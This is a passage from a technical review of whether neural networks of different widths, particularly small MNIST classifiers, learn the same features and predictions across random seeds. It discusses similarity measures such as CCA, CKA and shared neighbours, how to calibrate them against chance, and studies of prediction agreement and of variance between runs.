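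Hermann and Lampinen found that colour, shape and texture ranked in the same order in untrained networks as in trained ones. So the trained networks mostly learned the feature that was easiest to recover from random weights. This is evidence of a preference rather than chance, especially since they used the same starting weights across the image experiments.

A less reliable feature can win if it is easier to learn. In another experiment, networks without convolutions learned to classify strings of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each string contained an easy feature, which a weighted sum could extract, and the other half contained a difficult one, which required combining inputs nonlinearly. The difficult feature's accuracy was fixed at 90 per cent, but the networks relied more on the easy feature even when it was right only 80 per cent of the time.

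A single hidden unit that takes raw pixels as input has an even stronger bias of this kind, because it can only compute features that need one weighted sum. The seed can only affect which of these features the unit learns.

### Copying some features and averaging the rest

If a task needs more features than a network has units, each unit can either specialise in one feature or blend several. In *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023) studied this choice by training a "student" network of n hidden units to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher" network of k hidden units. The inputs were random, and the teacher's units had perpendicular incoming weights and contributed equally to its output.

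Şimşek and colleagues studied the case where the student has one unit (n = 1). For ReLU and several other activation functions, they proved that a working unit can stop changing during training only when its incoming weights point along the average of all the teacher's incoming weights, or in the opposite direction. Successful runs therefore agree, because each learns a blend of all the teacher's units.

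Larger students can end training in different arrangements. For an S-shaped activation function called erf, the best arrangement of copies and averages has n − 1 units that each copy a different teacher unit, while the last unit averages the rest. Training reached this arrangement from all 20 seeds when n was below about 0.46k. Above about 0.6k, every run ended with each student unit roughly copying a different teacher unit, and between these limits both outcomes occurred. The all-copy arrangement had the lower error only above about 0.75k, so every run between 0.6k and 0.75k ended in the worse of the two. ReLU students ended near similar arrangements, though not exactly at them.

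Runs can reach the same arrangement and still learn different features, because nothing in this task favours one teacher unit over another. An 8-unit student that copies seven of a teacher's 20 units can copy any of 77,520 different sets. If all sets are equally likely, two runs will share about 2.5 of their seven copied units on average, although their errors are identical.

So the narrowest networks need not vary the most. In this task, all runs with one unit learn the same solution, and runs start to differ at two units. But the features of real digits are not interchangeable, because some explain more of the data than others, and networks should be more likely to learn those. The inputs are also far from the random ones in the proof. A one-unit digit classifier may well learn a blend of features, but the theorem does not show that every run on MNIST learns the same blend.

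### How random is the choice?

The seed largely determines a run's outcome, so "random" can only mean that the outcome varies between seeds. Some features may still be more likely to be picked than others.

Zhang and colleagues separated two reasons why one feature emerges before another. In linear networks the data are responsible, because some directions grow faster than others in every unit. In networks whose hidden values depend on the square of their incoming weights, the start is responsible, because the unit with the largest starting weights pulls away from the rest. The simplest equation of this kind is

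dv/dt = v²

If two weights start at 0.010 and 0.009, the smaller is only about 0.08 when the larger reaches 1. The larger weight has gone from 11 per cent bigger than the smaller to about twelve times its size.

Their detailed analysis does not cover ReLU, but doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights doubles its value, as in a linear unit. So as long as the same images activate the unit, the data determine which direction it turns toward. The seed affects the result by setting which images activate the unit at the start and which way its outgoing weights point.

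Zhang and colleagues also proved that every resting point of a narrow network corresponds to a resting point of a wider one, usually a saddle. A one-unit network may therefore stop permanently at a feature that a wider network only passes through.

*The Accuracy Well* shows something similar on MNIST. Networks with very small starting weights first became fairly accurate while the loss barely moved, then their accuracy fell and recovered much later. At the low point, far fewer hidden units contributed to the choice between digits, and the networks predicted fewer of the ten digits. The rise, fall and recovery appeared with all five seeds, so they do not depend on one particular seed. The experiments do not show whether the same features survived the low point in each run.

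Measurements on larger networks also suggest that networks are more likely to learn common features. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2024), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, trained 20 convolutional networks on small colour photographs. They took the main directions of variation in each network's last hidden layer as its features, and counted two features as the same if their values on the test images were strongly correlated. The more images contained a feature, the more networks had learned it. Pairs of networks that shared many features also tended to make the same mistakes.

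Jiang and colleagues' results count against part of the multi-view model. Under that model, images with many features should be easy for every network, but the networks often disagreed on the photographs with the most features. Jiang and colleagues instead describe learning as a random draw of features, in which common features are more likely to be drawn. They do not derive this from gradient descent. Each network was also trained on its own random selection of 45,000 images, so some of the differences may come from the data rather than the seed.

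If a network has room for only one feature, such a draw would make separate runs agree only some of the time. Suppose three features are available, with frequencies in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1. Two runs would then learn the same feature 46 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if all three were equally likely.

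## How can two trained networks of any width be compared fairly?

To measure how often two runs learn the same feature, we need a rule for when two features count as the same. With one hidden unit per network, we can correlate the two units' values over a set of images. Several measures extend this idea to wider layers, and they vary in which differences between layers they ignore. Most have the flaw of scoring two unrelated wide networks higher than two unrelated narrow ones.

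The measures of hidden values all start from a table with one row for each of n images and one column for each of a network's h hidden units. Each entry is the unit's value for that image minus the unit's average over all n images. X is the table for one network and Y is the table for the other. The networks can differ in width, but the rows of X and Y must represent the same images in the same order.

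### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of the first network's units and the weighted sum of the second's that correlate most strongly. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the narrower network has no independent directions left. If that network has h units, this gives h correlations between 0 and 1. A common summary is the average of their squares:

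R² = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρₕ²) / h

A CCA score stays the same under any invertible linear map, meaning any reversible mixing or rescaling of the units. It therefore measures whether two networks share a feature space. For example, CCA gives a perfect 1 to the two ink networks described earlier, because one measured top and bottom ink and the other measured two reversible combinations of them.

CCA also ignores how much the hidden values vary along each direction, so a direction in which they barely vary counts as much as the main one. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found that many of the correlations were still changing long after a network's performance had settled. They treated the directions with these unstable correlations as noise and proposed a weighted average of the correlations, which gives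 more weight to directions that account for more of the hidden values.

### Linear CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) builds the weighting in. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks. Its linear form is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Each entry of XᵀY is proportional to the covariance between a unit in one network and a unit in the other. The numerator adds up the squares of these, and the denominator scales the result so that identical tables score 1. The same number also measures how well the two networks agree on which images are similar to each other.

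With one unit per network, X and Y are single columns x and y, and the formula becomes

CKA = (x · y)² / ((x · x)(y · y)) = r²

where r is the ordinary correlation between the two units' values. CCA gives the same number. A correlation of 0.5 therefore scores only 0.25, and a correlation of −0.9 scores 0.81, because squaring removes the sign.

This formula gives a sensible answer for the flipped units of the previous section, which have the same weight image with every sign reversed. If their weighted sums follow a bell curve centred on zero, their values after ReLU have a correlation of −0.47, so CKA is 0.22. A dead unit has no score, because its column is all zeros and the formula divides zero by zero.

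Linear CKA doesn't change if we swap units, rotate the hidden values or multiply them all by the same number. Unlike CCA, it does change under other invertible maps. If top ink and bottom ink are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the two ink networks have a CKA of 0.72, although they share a feature space.

Kornblith and colleagues consider this an advantage, because gradient descent learns strong directions first and they found that separately trained networks had similar strong directions. They also tested how well each measure could match layers between ten convolutional networks that differed only in their random start. Linear CKA matched layers correctly 99.3 per cent of the time, while no version of CCA exceeded 15.1 per cent. All the measures did reasonably well on transformers, the networks behind language models.

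For ReLU networks, however, this sensitivity can make two networks that compute the same function look different. If we scale up one unit of the top-and-bottom network tenfold and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the logits stay the same, but the network's CKA with the original falls to 0.71. Runs of the same recipe should rarely differ this much in scale, but it is safer to fix the scale before comparing them, for instance by rescaling each unit so that its incoming and outgoing weight vectors have the same length.

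CKA also can't confirm a proposed matching between the features of two networks, because the matching isn't part of its formula. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) points out that scrambling the matching with a random rotation leaves CKA unchanged.

### Shared nearest neighbours

A neighbour measure compares two networks using only which images each one places close together. For each image, it takes the ten nearest neighbours by hidden values in each network and computes the fraction that the two lists share. The score is the average of this fraction over all images. Stretching or compressing the distances doesn't change the score as long as each image keeps the same neighbours.

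Ties are a problem in very narrow networks. Suppose a one-unit network gives the value zero to 400 of 1,000 images. Each of these images is equally close to the other 399, and the program has to choose ten of those as neighbours. If it chooses at random, two copies of the same network will share only about 2.5 per cent of the neighbours of these images, and their overall score will be about 0.61 instead of 1. If it takes the first ten in the file, even unrelated networks will agree because of the file order.

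### Attribution maps

An attribution map shows how strongly each pixel affects an output, so comparing maps tests whether two networks rely on the same parts of an image. One simple version is the gradient, the rate at which a logit changes as each pixel changes. For digit k, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units has the gradient

Σ aₖⱼ wⱼ, summed over the units j that are active on the image

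Kumar's saliency maps for 4s and 9s approximate the size of this gradient. One can compare two networks by correlating their maps pixel by pixel for each image, then averaging the correlations over images. Subtracting the average map of the ten digits first is best, because a shift common to all the logits doesn't change the network's answer.

Attribution similarity doesn't depend on how the hidden layer produces its outputs, so swapping and scaling units can't affect it. But it can't detect internal differences that have no effect on the logits. A gradient also describes only how the logits respond to small changes in the image. As with weight images, the comparison should leave out pixels that are blank in every training image.

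In a one-unit network, the attribution map for any image that activates the unit is the unit's weight image, apart from sign and strength. Images that don't activate the unit give a blank map, which has no correlation with anything. Comparing attribution maps at this width therefore amounts to comparing the two networks' weight images.

### Why scores rise with width by chance

Each hidden unit produces n values, one per image, which define a direction in n-dimensional space. The feature space of k units is a k-dimensional subspace of that space. We can treat the feature spaces of two unrelated networks as random subspaces and calculate how much they overlap.

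Take a direction of length one in the first subspace. Its n squared coordinates add up to one, and on average each is 1/n, because a random direction favours none of them. If k of the coordinate axes span the second subspace, the part of the direction that lies in it has an average squared length of k/n. The same is true of every direction in the first subspace, so the average squared cosine between the two subspaces is k/n. For centred columns, a squared cosine is a squared correlation, so this is the CCA score to expect from two unrelated networks. (Centring removes one dimension, so the exact figure is k/(n − 1).)

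| Hidden units in each network | Chance level on 1,000 images | Chance level on 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

On 1,000 images, the score for two unrelated networks would rise from 0.002 to 0.5 as their width grew from two units to 500, which would look like convergence on a graph.

CCA stops working once a layer has at least as many units as there are images. Kornblith and colleagues proved that at such widths, any measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives the same score whatever the network has learned. With 1,000 independent units and 1,000 images, some weighted sum of the units can produce any list of 1,000 values. Every such network therefore has the same feature space on those images, even if its hidden values are random numbers.

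CKA escapes this theorem, but chance still raises its score. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give its exact average when the images of one network are shuffled:

chance level of CKA = √(d₁ × d₂) / (n − 1)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the effective dimensions of the two layers. If a layer's variance splits into shares p₁, p₂, … along its independent directions, its effective dimension is 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …). Ten equal shares give 10, which matches the k/n rule. If one direction has half the variance and nine others split the rest equally, the result is only 3.6. The chance level of CKA therefore depends on what a network has learned as well as on its width.

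Neighbour scores largely avoid the problem. On a set of n images, two unrelated networks of any width share on average 10/(n − 1) of each image's ten nearest neighbours, or about 1 per cent for 1,000 images.

### Finding the chance level by shuffling

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) estimate the chance level separately for each pair of networks instead of using a formula. They shuffle the rows of only the second table, so that one network's values for an image sit beside the other network's values for a different image. This removes any real correspondence between the tables but keeps each table's width and internal structure. They then recompute the score, and repeat the shuffle and scoring at least 200 times.

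The threshold τ is roughly the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ

For example, suppose a narrow pair scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.01, and a wide pair scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52. Their calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.17, so the two narrow networks are more alike.

Gröger and colleagues tested the method on random tables with 128 to 2,048 columns. Raw CKA rose with the number of columns relative to rows, while the calibrated score stayed at zero. They also proved that width inflates raw CKA even when two layers really are similar. For example, if two layers share half of their variance in a way that makes their true CKA 0.25, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the width grows and the number of images stays fixed. This happens because, with far more units than images, every image is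 nearly the same distance from every other, and any two such arrangements look alike.

Gröger and colleagues then returned to the claim that larger models come to represent the world in the same way. They compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 images with captions. The models' widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of images to eight times as many. Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which gives deeper models more chances to score high by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by also taking the highest score in each shuffle.

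The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models. Unbiased CKA is a version of CKA whose formula removes the chance level for a single pair of layers.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Shared neighbours (10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours (100) | 0.79 | 0.79 |

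Similarity still increased with capability on local measures, but much of this trend disappeared on global measures, which use the whole arrangement of images. All 204 pairs scored higher than the shuffles on both kinds of measure. Gröger and colleagues also found that the models agreed on which images were neighbours but not on how close they were.

### What this means for older claims about width

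A rise in raw CCA or CKA with width is not enough to show that wider networks are more alike. Older claims may still be right, since Gröger and colleagues did not retest them and the size of the chance effect depends on each study's widths and number of images.

Morcos and colleagues reported that wider convolutional networks are more similar. To keep the number of columns the same at every width, they compared a random subset of 128 filters from the final layer. They noted that this should, if anything, make the wide networks look less similar, since it leaves out more of their filters. Kornblith and colleagues reported a similar trend with ordinary CKA, so their result needs the correction more.

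### Three replies

The replies to Gröger and colleagues dispute what the surviving and vanishing trends mean, not whether chance raises the scores. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that neighbours among about 1,000 images only show whether two models agree on broad categories, because a set that small may contain no closer match. When they searched 15 million images, the share of the ten nearest neighbours that a vision model and a language model had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. On this view, the "local" agreement that survived calibration is the same coarse overlap that the global measures detect.

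*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main distinction is between which images are related and how far apart they are. Its global measure, which ignores distances, links all the images in each model by the shortest possible set of connections and counts the connections that two models share. This score kept its trend after calibration. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the shared connections joined an image to its nearest neighbour, so the score is only weak evidence of global agreement.

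Shi and colleagues themselves object to the search over layers. The threshold for the highest CKA score depends on the layer pair with the highest chance level, and that level can rise faster than the score as models grow. Calibration changed the size trend from 0.68 to −0.85 in one family of language models but barely changed it in another. When they compared fixed layers instead, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. That result is fragile because two of the families had only three sizes each, and a different way of normalising the hidden values reversed the trend in the one family where they report testing it.

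The two groups also disagree about unbiased CKA. Calibration removed its trend in Gröger and colleagues' data but hardly changed it in Shi and colleagues', perhaps because Gröger's group pooled several families and Shi's looked within each. Although the effect of width remains, this dispute doesn't matter for classifiers with one hidden layer, because two such classifiers have only one pair of layers to compare.

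### What to redo for small MNIST networks

The simplest precaution is to use all 10,000 test images, which lowers the chance level for 100 units to about 0.01. Shuffling is still worthwhile because it takes little compute and works for any measure of the hidden values. Unbiased CKA is another option. Shi and colleagues proved that its average under shuffling is exactly zero, with a typical deviation of 0.0014 on 1,000 images.

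Two digit classifiers can agree much more than a full shuffle would predict simply because they were trained on the same labels. Suppose both networks group 1,000 images perfectly by digit, with 100 images of each, but arrange the images within each digit at random. They would share about 10 per cent of each image's ten nearest neighbours, ten times the chance level. To test for agreement beyond what the labels could produce, we can shuffle images only within each digit. Gröger and colleagues recommend this kind of restricted shuffle when the data fall into groups.

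The images can also make networks look alike. Gröger and colleagues fed the same random inputs through unrelated random networks, and the calibrated CKA stayed at zero. But MNIST images are not random. Two 1s have much of their ink in the same place, and a wide layer of random weights will tend to give them similar hidden values. Two untrained wide networks could therefore score higher than the shuffled comparisons without having learned anything. Each width needs a second baseline from pairs of untrained networks, and an increase in similarity during training is better evidence of similar learning than a high final score.

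This baseline matters even more for attribution maps. The usual shuffle would compare one network's map for an image with the other's map for a different image. With one hidden unit, the map is nearly the same for every active image, so shuffling changes little. Pairs of untrained networks, or of networks trained on random labels, would give a better estimate of the agreement expected by chance.

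Averages can also hide the most important pattern in narrow networks, where some pairs may learn the same feature and others unrelated ones. An average CKA of about 0.46 for one-unit networks could mean that 46 per cent of pairs learned the same feature and the rest learned unrelated ones, or that every pair was moderately alike. A fair comparison should therefore show the spread of scores at each width. It should also allow for the overlap between pairs, since ten runs give 45 pairs but each run appears in nine of them.

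## Do wider networks make the same predictions more often?

Once networks are wide enough to fit their training data, widening them further makes the outputs of separate runs more similar. Two older studies found this on MNIST, and later work found it on harder tasks, with exceptions. Prediction agreement by itself is weaker evidence, because more accurate networks have to agree more often. In networks too narrow to fit their training data, extra width may make runs differ more.

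### How much agreement accuracy forces

Two networks that each classify 98 per cent of the test images correctly must agree on at least 96 per cent of them. Each is wrong on 2 per cent, so even if they never err on the same image, both are right on the remaining 96 per cent. With error rates e₁ and e₂:

agreement ≥ 1 − e₁ − e₂

At the accuracies Alpaydın measured, the guaranteed agreement between two networks rises from 88.7 per cent with 16 hidden units to 92.1 per cent with 32, whatever features they use. Two networks that are each right at most half the time, as the very narrowest may be, have no guaranteed agreement.

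Highly accurate runs must agree on most images, but less accurate runs can also agree closely. Alpaydın's classifier with no hidden layer was wrong on 7.66 per cent of the test images. Since all its runs converge towards the same minimum loss, fully trained runs should give the same answer on nearly every image, including the ones they get wrong. Adding 16 hidden units makes the classifier more accurate but probably makes its runs agree less.

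### Comparing mistakes and outputs

A fair comparison across widths has to remove the agreement that accuracy forces. One way is to count how often two networks make the same mistake. Suppose both have error rate e, they disagree on a share d of the images, and on a share m both are wrong but choose different digits. The share on which both give the same wrong digit is then

s = e − (d + m)/2

and s/e is the fraction of mistakes that they have in common. Two networks with 98 per cent accuracy and 98 per cent agreement share about half their mistakes, if m is close to zero. The estimate is noisy for wide networks, because at this accuracy each makes only 200 mistakes on the 10,000 test images.

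We can also compare the runs' outputs instead of their answers. For each image, we average the outputs of many runs and compute the mean squared distance of the runs' outputs from that average. This is the variance between runs, and the expected squared difference between two runs is twice as large. This variance includes differences that don't change the answer, such as when one run gives the correct digit a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.6.

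The variance of probabilities still depends partly on accuracy. A run's expected squared error is the squared error of the average output plus the variance, so the variance can't exceed that error. Logits don't have this limit, but they tend to grow during training, so their spread means little until we divide it by their typical size.

### Why disagreement often matches test error

Disagreement between two equally accurate networks can be anywhere from zero to twice their error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* that in practice it is often close to the error rate. They trained convolutional networks on the same 10,000 small colour photographs with different seeds. When only the starting weights differed, the mean test error was 33.7 per cent and the mean disagreement was 30.7 per cent. When only the data order differed,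 the figures were 33.5 and 30.2 per cent. In a broader set of experiments, disagreement also rose and fell with the small changes in error caused by varying width, depth and batch size.

If agreement exactly equalled accuracy at every width, both could rise from 90 to 98 per cent while the fraction of shared mistakes stayed at about half. The networks would then agree more often only because they made fewer mistakes.

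Jiang and colleagues proved that the disagreement rate between two runs equals the error rate on average if the runs, taken together, are calibrated. Suppose 80 per cent of runs classify an image as a 4 and 20 per cent classify it as a 9. Calibration means that 80 per cent of the images with this split are 4s and 20 per cent are 9s. Two random runs then disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A random run is wrong on 20 per cent of the 4s and 80 per cent of the 9s, so its error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.32.

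The link between disagreement and test error has held up better than the calibration-based explanation for it. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, tested 25 convolutional networks and found that test error rose almost linearly with disagreement, but calibration got worse as disagreement grew, even on ordinary test images. They also object that checking calibration on new data requires labels, when the method's appeal was that it seemed to estimate test error without them.

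Neither study covers very narrow networks, where the match between error and disagreement can fail completely. Nearly all of Jiang and colleagues' networks fitted their training data, but a digit classifier with a few hidden units cannot. The match also fails for fully trained runs of the classifier with no hidden layer, which make many mistakes but should hardly ever disagree. We therefore can't work out how often narrow networks agree from their accuracy alone.

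### Variance between runs on MNIST

In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018), Neal, Mittal and colleagues found that variance fell as networks with one hidden layer grew wider, and so did the error of the average output. At each width they trained 50 networks for about 500 passes over MNIST, each on its own random resample of the training images. They were testing the claim, made by Geman and colleagues in 1992 and standard for decades, that variance rises with the number of hidden units.

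These 50 networks differed in both data and seed, so the result doesn't isolate the seed. To separate the two, Neal and colleagues trained 100 networks per width, with ten seeds on each of ten resampled training sets, and split the variance as follows:

total variance = average variance between seeds on one training set + variance between training sets after averaging over seeds

On photographs of objects and of house numbers, the variance due to the random seed fell with width once the networks could fit their training data. The variance due to the training data rose slowly and then levelled off. Lower error therefore doesn't automatically reduce every kind of variance, which makes the fall in seed variance more informative. The MNIST results appear only as curves, with no numbers in the text, so they are better evidence for the direction of the change than for its rate.

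The trend held when Neal and colleagues cut the training set to 100 digits, provided that they tuned the step size for each width. With one step size for all widths, they got a U-shaped curve instead, which they attribute to the step size suiting some widths better than others. The trend also remained when they computed each step from all the training images instead of a small batch, so the starting weights alone can produce it. Variance rose slowly as they added layers, unlike when they widened the network.

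In a simpler task, networks learned a wave from 80 noisy points. Neal and colleagues drew the curves that 100 networks had learned at each width. The curves were much more alike with 1,000 hidden units than with 15, and more alike still with 10,000.

### The peak at the fitting threshold

Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, measured how fast separate runs become alike as networks grow. Their networks had five hidden layers of equal width and one output, whose sign classified the digit as odd or even. The input was the first ten principal components of the image's pixels. They trained each network on 10,000 images and did 20 runs at each size.

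Once the networks were large enough to fit the training data, the typical distance between one run's output and the average output across runs fell roughly as N^(−1/4), where N is the number of parameters. In these networks N grows with the square of the width h, so the distance falls roughly as 1/√h, and quadrupling the width roughly halves it. Width is the better basis for comparison with other networks, because in a classifier with one hidden layer N grows only in proportion to h.

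Geiger and colleagues' results also suggest that larger networks are more accurate partly because separate runs agree more. The test error of single networks fell as they grew, but the error of an average over 20 networks was almost constant beyond the threshold. So most of the gain from extra size came from runs differing less from their average. The theory predicts that this gain shrinks as N^(−1/2). Geiger and colleagues got an exponent of −0.42 when they fitted it to their data, so the law is approximate over the sizes they tested.

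The spread peaked near the smallest size that could fit all the training images. The loss they used reaches zero only when the output is at least 1 on every image of one class and at most −1 on every image of the other. Just above the threshold, a network can separate the classes only by a tiny margin. If the margin is 0.01 when the outputs have an ordinary size, training has to make the outputs 100 times larger to bring it up to 1. Geiger and colleagues argue that the available margin shrinks in proportion to N − N*, where N* is the threshold, so the outputs grow as

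1 / (N − N*)

and differences between runs grow with them.

Multiplying every output by 100 would not change any answer. But test error peaked at the same network size, so the border between odd and even digits probably also differed between runs. A likely reason is that a network barely large enough to fit its training images has to bend the border around the hardest ones, and the border's shape elsewhere then depends heavily on the initial weights.

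Stopping training earlier lowers the peak. Geiger and colleagues expect the peak to form very slowly and look blurred with cross-entropy, the usual loss for digit classifiers, so an ordinary MNIST experiment might show only a slight bump.

The power law does not apply below the threshold, and a classifier with a handful of hidden units is below it when trained on all 60,000 digits. Below the threshold, the spread between runs increases as width approaches the peak, so widening a network must make its runs less alike over some range of widths. Nobody seems to have measured that range for ten-digit classifiers with one hidden layer.

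### A limit on disagreement that doesn't require accuracy

A theorem from February 2026 connects agreement to how much a network would gain from being twice as wide. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, start from an identity for any two networks:

D = 2 × (E₁ + E₂ − 2E_avg)

The mean squared difference between two networks' outputs is D = 2(E₁ + E₂ − 2E_avg), where E₁ and E₂ are the networks' mean squared errors and E_avg is the mean squared error of their averaged output. For example, if the correct output is 1 and the networks give 0.6 and 1.2, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04. Their average, 0.9, has a squared error of 0.01. The formula gives D = 2 × (0.20 − 0.02) = 0.36, which is the square of the difference between 0.6 and 1.2.

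The average of two networks with h hidden units is itself a network with 2h units, which we can build by placing the two side by side and halving their outgoing weights and output biases. If both networks have the lowest error possible at width h, their average can't do better than the best network at width 2h. Therefore:

D ≤ 4 × (lowest error at width h − lowest error at width 2h)

If the lowest errors were 0.10 at 16 units and 0.08 at 32, D could be at most 0.08. If they were 0.050 and 0.049, D could be at most 0.004. If D were any larger, the average of the two networks would have a lower error than the best network of twice the width, which is impossible.

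If doubling the width would barely improve the networks, separate runs have to agree, even if they are quite inaccurate. Eaton and colleagues suggest this may help explain why separate runs of larger networks agree so well. On MNIST, accuracy was still improving noticeably between 16 and 32 units, so the bound on disagreement is probably loose for tiny classifiers. Networks can still agree when the bound is loose. For example, linear networks with one hidden unit may gain a lot from a second, yet all their fully trained runs compute the same function.

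The main weakness is the assumption that training finds nearly the best network of its size. If both networks have errors 0.01 above the lowest possible, the limit on D rises by 0.04. A narrow ReLU network can get stuck at a much higher error, and two runs stuck at different solutions can disagree a lot.

### Comparing networks of different widths

Runs at one width could agree with each other and still differ from wider networks. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, compared networks of different widths at the same point in training. They set the starting weights and step sizes by a rule called μP, which keeps the hidden units learning at a similar rate at any width. In most experiments, the networks saw fresh data at every step instead of repeating examples.

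The width needed for the loss curves to nearly match depended on the task. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, about 128 channels per layer were enough to keep the curves close for one pass through the data. On ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the curves stayed close for four passes at about 512 channels. Language models trained on Wikipedia text needed a width of about 4,000.

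Networks with equal losses can still give different answers, so Vyas and colleagues tracked the logit of the correct class on individual test examples. As networks got wider, these logits moved closer to those of the widest network, and the differences between successive widths shrank. This is stronger evidence of similarity than matching predictions, because two networks can choose the same class with very different logits.

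Trained networks of different widths also matched internally. They had similar distributions of hidden values and similar patterns of resemblance between images, and their CKA with the widest network rose towards 1. In language models, the attention matrices, which record how strongly each word draws on the others, also became nearly identical. Vyas and colleagues did not subtract a chance level from CKA, but their results on single logits don't depend on CKA.

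On ImageNet and text, the match broke down as training went on, and narrower networks fell behind first. Vyas and colleagues separated two causes. One was variance between random starts, which can be removed by averaging several networks. This variance fell in proportion to 1/width, as the rule from Geiger and colleagues predicts. The other was a bias that averaging cannot remove, so averages of many narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one. At small widths, this bias was much larger than the variance.

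Repeated data caused further differences. When the networks trained repeatedly on the same 200,000 images, their training losses no longer converged at the widths tested, although the bias and variance on test images still approached zero. With 50,000 images and half the labels noisy, variance between runs was much larger, and some averages of narrower networks beat averages of wider ones. MNIST classifiers also train on the same images many times, but their labels are mostly clean, so the first experiment is the closer parallel. Vyas and colleagues did not test MNIST. In a simple task with fully connected networks, they found that the loss curves matched well under μP but not under the standard scaling, so ordinary MNIST recipes may behave differently.

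### Agreement figures from 2026

Recent work reports prediction agreement directly but rarely varies width. Kazanskii (2026), in *FlowGenesis*, trained small recurrent networks, whose hidden units feed back into one another, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST. The networks added and removed units during training, starting with 20, 40, 80 or 160 and ending with averages of 51 to 62. Among networks with the same starting size, different seeds agreed on 90.3 to 91.5 per cent of test images. Agreement between different starting sizes was about the same, as expected, since all the networks ended at nearly the same width.

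Kazanskii used the same method on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and news articles (AG News). The table shows agreement between networks with different starting sizes.

| Data | Accuracy at the end of training | Agreement | Agreement that accuracy guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.7% to 87.0% | 90.8% to 91.0% | About 74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.1% to 49.3% | 55.0% to 56.5% | None |
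| AG News | 89.0% to 89.2% | 84.4% to 84.8% | About 78% |

The networks were more accurate on news than on clothing but agreed less. By the formula for shared mistakes, two clothing classifiers gave the same wrong answer on roughly 30 to 65 per cent of the images that each got wrong. For news, the figure was at most about 30 per cent. Disagreement was below the error rate on both image sets but above it on news, so the match that Jiang and colleagues found between disagreement and error rate does not always hold.

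The pattern of disagreements can show whether runs have learned one function or several. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), pairs of networks from a set of 50 trained on a number theory problem agreed on 99.2 per cent of answers on average, and every pair agreed on at least 98.8 per cent. All the pairs disagreed about equally often, as we would expect if the networks shared one function and made small independent errors. If each run of a one-unit digit classifier learns one of a few distinct features, the runs should instead form clusters, with high agreement within each cluster and low agreement between clusters.

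Anyone comparing widths also has to choose how long to train each network. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) measures class stability, roughly how much an image can change before the network's answer changes, in MNIST networks with 128 to 16,384 units per layer. The narrowest networks needed up to seven passes over the data to reach 99 per cent training accuracy, and the widest needed only two. In eight-layer networks, stability rose steadily with width across the whole range only when every network trained for seven passes. Prediction agreement could be just as sensitive to training length.

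Networks that agree on test images may still disagree on slightly altered versions of them. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) found, in an MNIST check with five seeds, that the size of the change needed to flip an answer varied less between seeds than between images. But *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness, the share of test images for which a program can prove that no small change alters the answer, differed by 83 percentage points between the best and worst of ten seeds. Part of that gap may come from how easily the program can analyse each network, since an answer can be stable even when the program fails to prove it.

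## Do wider networks come to use the same feature space?

In experiments on larger networks, separate runs have more similar hidden layers when the networks are wide. This is indirect evidence about tiny MNIST classifiers, because the networks tested had several layers and wide layers can look alike before training. The claim that wider networks respond to similar parts of the input also needs to be made precise, and one way is to identify the directions in pixel space that the hidden units respond to.

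### The directions a first layer responds to

Let W be the table of incoming weights, with one row per hidden unit and one column per pixel. If we change an image by a small step v, which lists a change for each of the 784 pixels, the weighted sum of unit j changes by wⱼ · v. Squaring these changes and adding them over all the units gives the layer's total response:

(w₁ · v)² + … + (wₕ · v)² = vᵀ(WᵀW)v

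The matrix WᵀW therefore records how strongly the layer responds to any change in the image. Suppose images had only two pixels and a layer had two units with weights (2, 0) and (1, 1). WᵀW then has rows (5, 1) and (1, 1). Brightening the first pixel by 1 changes the two units' sums by 2 and 1, and squaring and adding these changes gives a total response of 4 + 1 = 5. Brightening the second pixel by 1 gives a response of only 1. These two responses are the diagonal of the matrix. For real digits, the diagonal has one number per pixel, so we can draw it as a picture.

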